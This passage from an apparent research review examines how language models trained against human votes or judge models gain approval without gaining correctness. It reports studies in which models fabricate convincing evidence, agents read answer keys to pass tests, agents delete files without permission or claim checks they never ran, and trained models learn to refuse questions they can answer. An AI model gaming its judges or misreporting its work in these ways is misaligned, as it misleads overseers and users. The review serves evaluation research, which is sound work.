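They trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students also mostly wrote simple tests. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

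| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but a gate that promoted whichever version people approved more often would have promoted all three trained models. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. After training, programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

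Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

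Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the arena-based reward, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer model, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen no improvement. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but perhaps not all of the difference between the two studies.

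In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many companies have to shorten texts in training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real overseers cannot read every long source. The second point has some merit, since a voter who asks a chatbot about a long contract may not read the contract either. But their own paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions.

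Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three models. The original finding that those trained models fooled people more often still stands, but it is much weaker evidence that training on human preferences normally produces such models. Together, the two studies suggest that the outcome depends on what information the model and the judge have. If the model has the information to answer correctly and the reward model can recognise a correct answer, answering correctly is a good way to win approval.

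### Ranking agents by what they do

Votes are even less informative about agents, which may take hundreds of actions before they report back. A user who reads only the final message can't tell whether the agent ran the checks it mentions. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents with signals from real sessions instead of pairwise votes, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to ask again. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions on unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished work. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run.

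These signals also need someone to decide what counts as success. Arena's first measure of steerability (how well an agent responds to correction) counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that got everything right earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena extended the measure to every turn it can assess. Its measure of errors in command-line use had a similar flaw and also counted some harmless results, such as empty searches, as failures. Arena fixed this in October by having a language model decide whether each command had really failed, which means that part of the ranking again depends on a judge model's accuracy.

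## Optimising against a fixed judge

After training that rewarded approval, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments gained approval without becoming more useful or correct. This is a Goodhart effect, in which a measure diverges from what it was meant to measure once people select or train on it. Scores from judge models can diverge in the same way. The simplest case is a fixed judge, whose parameters and instructions stay the same while the model it judges changes.

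### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Any of them can lead a developer to promote the wrong challenger.

A regressional effect occurs when the measure is the goal plus noise. A developer who promotes the best scorer among 20 checkpoints gets one whose score is partly luck, which is the winner's curse again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that expected quality still rises with the score if true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. With other kinds of noise, expected quality can fall as the score rises. If large errors are common enough that their distribution has a thicker tail than that of true quality, an extreme score usually means an extreme error. *On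 Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that score and quality can then be negatively correlated among the top scorers.

In an extremal effect, the measure and the goal move together over the usual range but stop doing so outside it. Suppose that among answers of up to 500 words, longer ones tend to be better. A judge that has learned to prefer longer answers may then promote a challenger that always writes 3,000 words. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

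A causal effect arises when a measure and a goal share a cause, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Careful writers tend to cite sources and get their facts right, so citations are reasonable evidence of accuracy. But a developer who trains a challenger to add citations can raise its win rate without making it more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), rephrasing that added no meaning similarly raised the pass rate on a judge's test of reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%.

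An adversarial effect requires a system that works to exploit the measure. In the same study, some agents did this by reading the answer key during the test. Across six sets of tests, the runs that did so all scored 100%, while honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%, so a gate based only on scores would have promoted the agents that cheated.

### Why an accurate judge can fail

A judge's accuracy is an average over the answers used to test it. Suppose a judge scores every answer correctly except one rare kind of wrong answer, which it scores highest of all. If 2% of a model's answers are of this kind, the judge is 98% accurate on them overall.

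In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to each question and the judge picks the one it rates highest. The judge picks a wrong answer whenever at least one of the n is of the rare kind, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98^n. That probability is 18% for n = 10 and 87% for n = 100, even though the judge is right about 98% of ordinary answers.

Preference training goes further than sampling because it makes the rare kind of answer more common and can produce kinds that the original model almost never wrote. Testing on the original model's answers would reveal little about either kind.

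Developers can also overestimate a judge when they select it for agreeing with a small set of human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a subset of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed with the human labels only 51.9% of the time.

### How much optimisation a judge can take

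Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a model optimises harder against a judge. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels and used them as judges.

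To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original one. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. It equals 0 for n = 1, about 1.4 for n = 10 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d = √KL, the gain in true quality closely followed

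R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the judge. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the derivative α − 2βd is zero, with a gain of α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the selected answers are worse than the original model's. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 148 answers per question, and the gain falls to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million.

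Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. They attribute part of α to the regressional effect, which lowers the slope, and most of β to the extremal effect, which makes quality fall. Larger judges had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before quality fell. For reinforcement learning, the data fitted R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early.

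More labelled comparisons also made judges more robust, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the judge, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ the standard deviation of true quality, and p the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. In their model, where quality is normally distributed, the gain is at most

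σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because the judge has information only about the answers in its M comparisons, and M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. About 2pM of these answers suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average.

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the guaranteed limit and risks exploiting the judge's errors. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires roughly squaring the number of relevant comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, and raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

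Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest true score that best-of-n sampling reached grew almost exactly with √(log M). For the smallest judge, log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

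Both studies use the score of a large reward model as the measure of true quality, so errors that this model shares with the smaller ones do not show up. To find such errors, researchers need a check that is not itself a judge.

### The hidden-anchor study

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, whose answers are known. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on its own verdicts:

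1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. An answer consists of a final result and a short explanation.
2. The same model, with instructions to act as a strict grader, reads the question and one answer and gives a score between 0 and 1. It sees no reference answer. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. For each question, the program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one for preference training.
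4. The loop runs again with the updated model.

The anchor, hidden from the judge, was a program that compared final results with the known answers to 1,319 separate test questions.

Over three repetitions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% on average, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. A gate that compared the two versions by the judge's approval would have promoted the new one, and a developer without the anchor would have reported a model that was right 94% of the time. When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

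Two controls help identify the cause. In the first, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average and no more elaborate, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. In the second, the reward came from the known answers instead of the judge. The judge's pass rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by 3 points.

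### The bound on the gap

Zhou's bound follows from counting the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is

P = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

P − a = (1 − a)f − am.

Since f cannot exceed 1 and m cannot be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. This means a judge can overrate a model only on wrong answers.

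This ceiling holds for any judge because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Zhou adds evidence of how close training comes to the ceiling. The ceilings below use the accuracy before training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
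| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| 4B model, normal reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not given |

A judge can be poor even when the gap is small. In the third row, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because few answers were wrong. Successor selection often has to distinguish versions that differ on just those few answers.

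### Other judges and panels of judges

If the trained model had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge should have caught its errors. Zhou showed the model's answers to judges from other developers and to larger models from the same family, none of which were used in the training. The table shows one of the three repetitions. The last column is the percentage of right answers that a judge accepted after training, minus the percentage of wrong answers it accepted.

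| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Lead of right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% | 6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 83% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 17 points |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% | 9 points |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this repetition and 65% on average over all three repetitions. Its strictest member alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only about two percentage points. If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have accepted 47%. Of the 255 wrong answers that the whole panel accepted only after training, 117 replaced answers that no member had accepted.

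Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to the same thing, how plausible an answer looks. If greater plausibility makes each judge more likely to accept an answer, it does the same for any panel, whether the panel needs one vote, a majority or all of them. The data don't fully support the assumption of this shared response, since the judges' errors had correlations of only 0.29 to 0.38, and Llama accepted answers much less readily than Gemma.

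Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that convinced all three judges from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) averaged the verdicts of four models instead. This made the reward smoother, but after long training accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising.

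Panels can also share unjustified doubts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that one of the models already answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model refused 98% of the other questions about such capitals that it had been able to answer before. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on its votes refused 85% and 95% of those other questions.

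When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", models trained by single judges gave the right capital for at least 90% of the questions they had refused, so they still had the knowledge. Their overall accuracy and number of refusals looked the same as those of models trained by an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. A developer who compared versions on those two numbers would have missed the loss.

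### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tried several ways to make the judge harder to fool. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. The successful method required the judge to write down its own answer before any comparison, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. This reduced false acceptances to 1.2% on the same 128 questions, even though the judge could see the model's answer the whole time.

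The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts has a bound in this case too. Let s be the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the model got wrong. If the judge answers independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so it accepts at most 1 − s of them. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it worked alone, which gives a limit of about 7%. It accepted 71.9%, so the instruction to solve the problem did not make its verdict independent of the answer it was shown.

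Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used it to provide the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training, and the model's accuracy stayed about the same. A trustworthy judge stops a gate from promoting false improvements, but it does not make the model more accurate.

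Part of the benefit may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In a repeat of the experiment that trained Gemma-3-12B, the judge that solved problems first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. Answering first also fails to help if the judge cannot do the task. On programming problems where the judge chose among 16 candidates, it cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23, but raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64. The method also needs answers that a program can check for a match. Two good essays on the same question will differ, so a judge that has written its own essay still has to decide how good the other one is.

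### How far Zhou's result extends

Zhou's most striking numbers come from an artificial restriction. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, so it solved only about a fifth of problems that it could mostly solve otherwise. With normal reasoning, accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was 9 to 13 points. The restriction also left little room for any reward to improve accuracy, since even training on the known answers added only 3 points. The lack of improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence against judges, and the rise in the pass rate is the more important finding.

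The effect also occurs without suppressed reasoning. In an experiment on programming problems, Zhou let Qwen3-1.7B reason normally and used best-of-n sampling instead of training. With one candidate per problem, the model's verdicts on its own programs overstated their quality by 20 points. When it chose the best of 16, the overstatement was 59 points, and the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. In both experiments, most answers were wrong.

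The result was also less consistent with Gemma-3-12B. Training it on its own verdicts inflated its pass rate by 16 to 21 points in three of five repetitions and not at all in the other two.

Yue and Vance give another reason for caution. One of their graders accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a model to learn. After a model was trained against it, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the same as chance. The model had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the effect appeared on questions outside the training set. This is probably because Zhou's model wrote explanations, while Yue and Vance's gave answers of a few words. Yue and Vance found that models carry over a rewarded feature of form, such as length, to new questions, and a convincing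 style of explanation would be such a feature.

### A calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, obtained a much better result from a judge without reference answers. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Their judge had about 27 billion parameters. It read a problem and a solution, and returned a probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers asked each question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results to remove position bias. They then corrected this average, p, with

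r = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A log(p / (1 − p)) + B))).

They fitted the constants A and B to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed from then on.

The number r was the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. Training ran for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems under different rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
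|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same-size judge with a simpler way of reading its verdict | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Known answers | 76.9% |

The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy throughout training, so the judge was slightly too strict, but training did not widen the gap. Training with a random reward helped less, so the improvement was not just an effect of this kind of training.

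It is less clear that calibration made the difference. The simpler judge used the same underlying model and had the same correction, yet its probabilities were about half as accurate. Its estimates also stayed below the true values, and the 1.3-point difference between the two trained models is within the noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train against an uncorrected judge, and they ran each condition only once, on mathematics alone.

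The judge's calibration did not carry over to harder problems. In a second experiment, the model trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The model still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when it trained on the known answers.

### What decides the outcome

The model's low accuracy alone does not explain why Zhou's judge failed and Agnihotri and Kapoor's did not. On the hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor's model was right even less often than Zhou's, so the gap could have reached 83 points, but it was 11. Their judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run, whereas Zhou's accepted 65% before training began.

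Zhou proposes a warning score that multiplies the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start by the share of answers that are wrong. The score is about 0.51 for Zhou's main experiment and about 0.08 for the hard problems. A developer can compute it before training from a few hundred answers to problems with known solutions. However, it only ranks risks, and it cannot account for kinds of answers that the model has not yet written.

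The rates of false acceptance probably differed mainly because the judges differed in strength relative to the models they trained. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times as large as the model it trained, while Zhou's judge was the same model as the one being trained. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) also paired a strong judge with a weak model. DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated how likely it was that it had written each answer itself, and Qwen2.5-1.5B trained to raise that estimate. Nobody asked the judge about correctness, but the small model's accuracy rose by 5 to 13 points in each of four subjects. Such results may partly come from the transfer of knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one, which would not help a developer whose incumbent is already the best model available.

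A judge of equal strength can also work for a while if the model can already produce some right answers. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, using the model's own probability that its answer was correct as the reward. The model size, task and kind of judge were similar to Zhou's, but this model could write out its reasoning. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the same as when it was trained with known answers. When some of a model's attempts are right and the judge prefers them, training can raise the reward by making those attempts more common. Zhou's restricted model produced fewer right answers, and its judge barely distinguished them from wrong ones.

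The amount of training also matters. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training well after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions began to include phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the judge accepted them. The best checkpoints in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* were often not the last ones either. Agnihotri and Kapoor's 100 steps therefore show that a strong judge can withstand moderate optimisation, but not what would have happened after 1,000 steps.

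Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by showing the judge the true answer to 1% of the training questions. This is encouraging for weak transfer, because it suggests that a small supply of known answers can do much to prevent collapse. It does not support strong transfer, because those answers are an outside measure.

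## Self-rewarding loops and judge drift

Most of the judges in the last section stayed fixed while a model trained against them. In a self-rewarding loop, a model trains on preferences that it assigns to its own answers, so every round of training also changes the judge. If a model that answers better also judges better, the loop could improve the model beyond what a fixed judge would allow. But the judge could also get worse, and nothing inside the loop would reveal it.

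Judge drift, the loss of a judge's accuracy over time, can have two causes. The first is a change in the judge's parameters. These always change when the judge is also the model in training, and *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) points out that they also change when developers refit a separate scorer between rounds. The second is a change in the answers being judged, which can make even a fixed judge less accurate.

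### Scores from a changing judge

Let J₁(A₁) be the average score that the judge of round 1 gives to the answers of round 1, and J₂(A₂) the same for round 2. The change between the rounds is

J₂(A₂) − J₁(A₁) = [J₂(A₂) − J₂(A₁)] + [J₂(A₁) − J₁(A₁)].

The first bracket compares new answers with old ones under the same judge. The second compares two judges on the same answers, and it can be large even if the model has not improved. For example, if the new judge scores every answer half a point higher, the average rises by half a point. A developer who records only J₁(A₁) and J₂(A₂) cannot separate the two parts, so a rising score does not show that the answers improved. Having the new judge rescore the old answers would separate the two parts.

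A match between two versions avoids part of this problem. One judge scores both sides, so a uniform shift in its scores cancels out, but a change in which kinds of answers it favors does not. If training makes a model write longer answers and also score them higher, the new version will tend to win a match that it judges itself. The old version could judge instead, but it would be a fixed judge scoring new kinds of answers. Zhou used a frozen judge like this and found that the judge accepted more wrong answers after training.

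### The self-rewarding loop step by step

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 3,200 human-written example answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model evaluate answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations whose scores agreed with the human ranking. The result was the first version, M1. Each later version came from the following steps:

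1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts that imitate the human-written ones.
2. The current version writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same version scores every answer three times, and a program averages the scores. The instructions award up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the program discards the pair.
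5. The current version trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. The new version then writes and judges the answers for the next round.

M2 trained on 3,964 such pairs and M3 on 6,942. Only two of the three versions with published results came from self-assigned rewards. The win rates in the table are against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4. The last two columns give accuracy on tests with known answers.

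| Version | Win rate | Average length in characters | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Natural Questions (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% | 35.5% |
| M2 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| M3 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% | 31.9% |

The loop had no gate between rounds, so each new version replaced the last without having to beat it. A gate would have made no difference here, because M2 and M3 each beat the version before. On a separate set of 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2 to M1 in 55.5% of cases and M1 to M2 in 11.7%, and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win, M2's win rate against M1 was about 72%, and M3's against M2 was about 68%.

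Although the model assigned its own rewards, each round also used an outside judge. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the latest checkpoint's answers with those of the previous checkpoint, and Yuan and colleagues used its verdicts to decide when to stop training.

GPT-4 had no role in the training, so its verdicts are better evidence than the model's own scores. But GPT-4 also judged without reference answers, and the later answers it rated higher were more than twice as long as the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which version had written them, and the later versions did better against a baseline. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of GPT-4's judging, though people can favour long answers too.

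The tests with known answers give no evidence that the model became more accurate. From M1 to M3, its scores fell by 2 to 4 points on four of the five tests in the main results and stayed the same on the fifth. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change or even a drop, because the training prompts had little to do with these tests. The loop may have taught the model to present what it already knew in a way that readers prefer, which is a gain for some uses.

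The judge's agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points, although the loop never trained it on further judging examples. But people wrote the answers in this test, so the test doesn't measure how well M3 judged its own, much longer answers.

### Self-rewarding in mathematics

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests both the original loop and a modified one on mathematics. In the modified loop, the model writes six candidates for each step of a solution, compares them in pairs and continues from the winner. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of problems with known answers.

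| Model and loop | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, step by step | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole answers | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, step by step | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Six problems account for the larger model's decline in the last round of the original loop. It solved four fewer of the 40 problems in one competition set and two fewer of the 30 in another, while its accuracy on the larger sets hardly changed. This suggests that scoring whole answers had no clear effect on mathematical accuracy, rather than that the model collapsed.

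Judging individual steps worked better. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH, one of the larger test sets. But it learned to judge steps partly from examples that Zhang and colleagues prepared with a reward model trained on labelled solution steps and with OpenAI's o1, a much stronger model. The model then trained on its own verdicts for three rounds and its accuracy rose, which is weak transfer.

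### Training the judge on its own judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the judge deliberately. A single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes answers, judges them, and then compares its own judgments as a meta-judge.

In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times. For each prompt, a program selects the answer whose 11 scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and decides which judgment in each pair is more accurate. The program uses these decisions to calculate an Elo rating for each judgment. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments form a preference pair that is used to train the model as a judge.

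The answers form preference pairs much as in the earlier loop, but with a correction for length. The program prefers the shortest of the answers that score close to the best and rejects the longest of those that score close to the worst. The first two rounds trained the model on both answers and judgments, and the last two on answers only.

| Version | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length in characters | Judge's agreement with people |
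|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 1,899 | 62.8% |
| After initial training on judging examples | 25.5% | 1,943 | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 1,949 | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 2,001 | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 2,064 | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 2,003 | 63.0% |

GPT-4 was again the judge, and the win rate rose by 16.5 points, 2.6 of which came from the initial training on human-ranked examples. Response length hardly changed, so this gain is harder to dismiss than the one in the original loop. On Arena-Hard, whose prompts are less like the training prompts, the four rounds raised the score from 24.2% to 29.1%.

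Meanwhile, the meta-judge had become almost useless. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2. When the judgments gave the same score, its position bias grew from 48% to 88%. Since the judgments it compares concern the same answer, preferring the higher score trains the judge to give high scores regardless of quality.

The paper also measures the effect on the judge directly, by having successive judges score the same answers, all written by the original model. The mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The answers had not changed, so the whole increase came from the judge. This increase is the second bracket of the formula above, measured on its own. A developer who tracked only the average self-assigned score could have seen a 0.6-point rise from a model whose answers had not improved.

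### How gains and drift occur together

The win rate could rise while the judge also gives higher scores to answers of the same quality, because preference training uses only the order of the scores for each prompt. Suppose a judge scores four answers 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.2. If its successor adds 0.6 to each score, the same two answers form the preference pair, so the model learns the same thing. This drift doesn't harm training until the scores reach the maximum.

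When scores are near the maximum, the differences between them shrink and ties become common. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the judge's generous scoring made this problem worse. The judge also gave fractional scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole points, and this preserved some distinctions between good answers.

Drift in how the judge ranks answers is more serious, because it changes what the model learns. The judge's agreement with human rankings peaked in round 2 and then returned to about its starting level, even though the win rate kept rising. The decline began when the loop stopped training the judge on judgments. Training on answers alone still changed the judge, because it shares parameters with the model that writes them. Another possible reason, which the paper suggests, is that the model's answers had moved away from the human-written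 answers in the test.

A judge that agrees with people only 63% of the time can still drive improvement, because its small advantage over chance adds up across thousands of pairs. The loop could therefore produce better answers for several rounds without a better judge. A comparison run with the same length correction but no meta-judge also reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on training the judge. By round 4, the two judges agreed with GPT-4 equally often on pairs they had chosen themselves.

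The developers also set the length correction and picked a checkpoint separately in each round, so people were still guiding the loop. The four rounds are good evidence of weak transfer on tasks where GPT-4's preferences are a reasonable guide, but they provide little evidence of what a generous, nearly saturated judge would do over forty rounds.

### When good and bad answers look alike

A self-rewarding loop can also stall without judge drift. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the original loop for four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini, an outside judge, score the preference pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold. As the model improved, its worst answers improved too and its answers became less varied.

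This weakens the training signal. For one pair, DPO changes the parameters in proportion to

(1 − s) × (∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)).

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the model learns the pair. If the model barely distinguishes the two answers, their directions nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing.

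The remedy adds answers from other versions of the model. If the original model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst, the original model's answer becomes the rejected one. A temporary model is then trained one step ahead on the resulting pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it supplies the preferred answer if it can produce one that scores higher than the current model's best. The current model still assigns all the scores.

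After two rounds of this, which used about as much computation as four ordinary rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the original loop. Using old answers without the temporary model gave 29.1% after four rounds, so the old answers accounted for most of the improvement. The advantage was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 33.7% against 32.9%.

Accuracy on known-answer tests also rose modestly. On GSM8K, it went from 53.0% before the loop to 55.0% with the original method and 56.3% with the new one. Using old answers maintains the contrast, but it also rewards the model for any difference from its earlier self, and whether those differences are improvements still depends on the judge.

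Wang and colleagues also replaced self-judging with an outside judge, AutoJ, in two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the model itself, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. The model's familiarity with its own answers therefore gave it no special advantage in judging them.

### What the guarantees of January 2026 guarantee

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a self-rewarding loop becomes reliable over many rounds, even from a poor start. Their definition of the reward matters a great deal. In the experiments above, the model reads an answer and writes a verdict on it. In the theorem, the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer,

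r(y) = log π(y),

so an answer counts as good to the extent that the model was already likely to write it. Each round maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the current model. With unlimited data, the exact solution is

π_new(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + β).

Each round therefore shifts probability toward the answers the model already favors. Suppose a model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 60% and 40%, and β is 1. The first answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two, and 96% after three. A smaller β needs more rounds to reach the same result. The ranking of the answers never changes, so if the first answer is wrong, the loop makes the model nearly certain of a wrong answer.

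The theorem covers the realistic case, with n training examples per round. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is bounded, up to constants and logarithms, by

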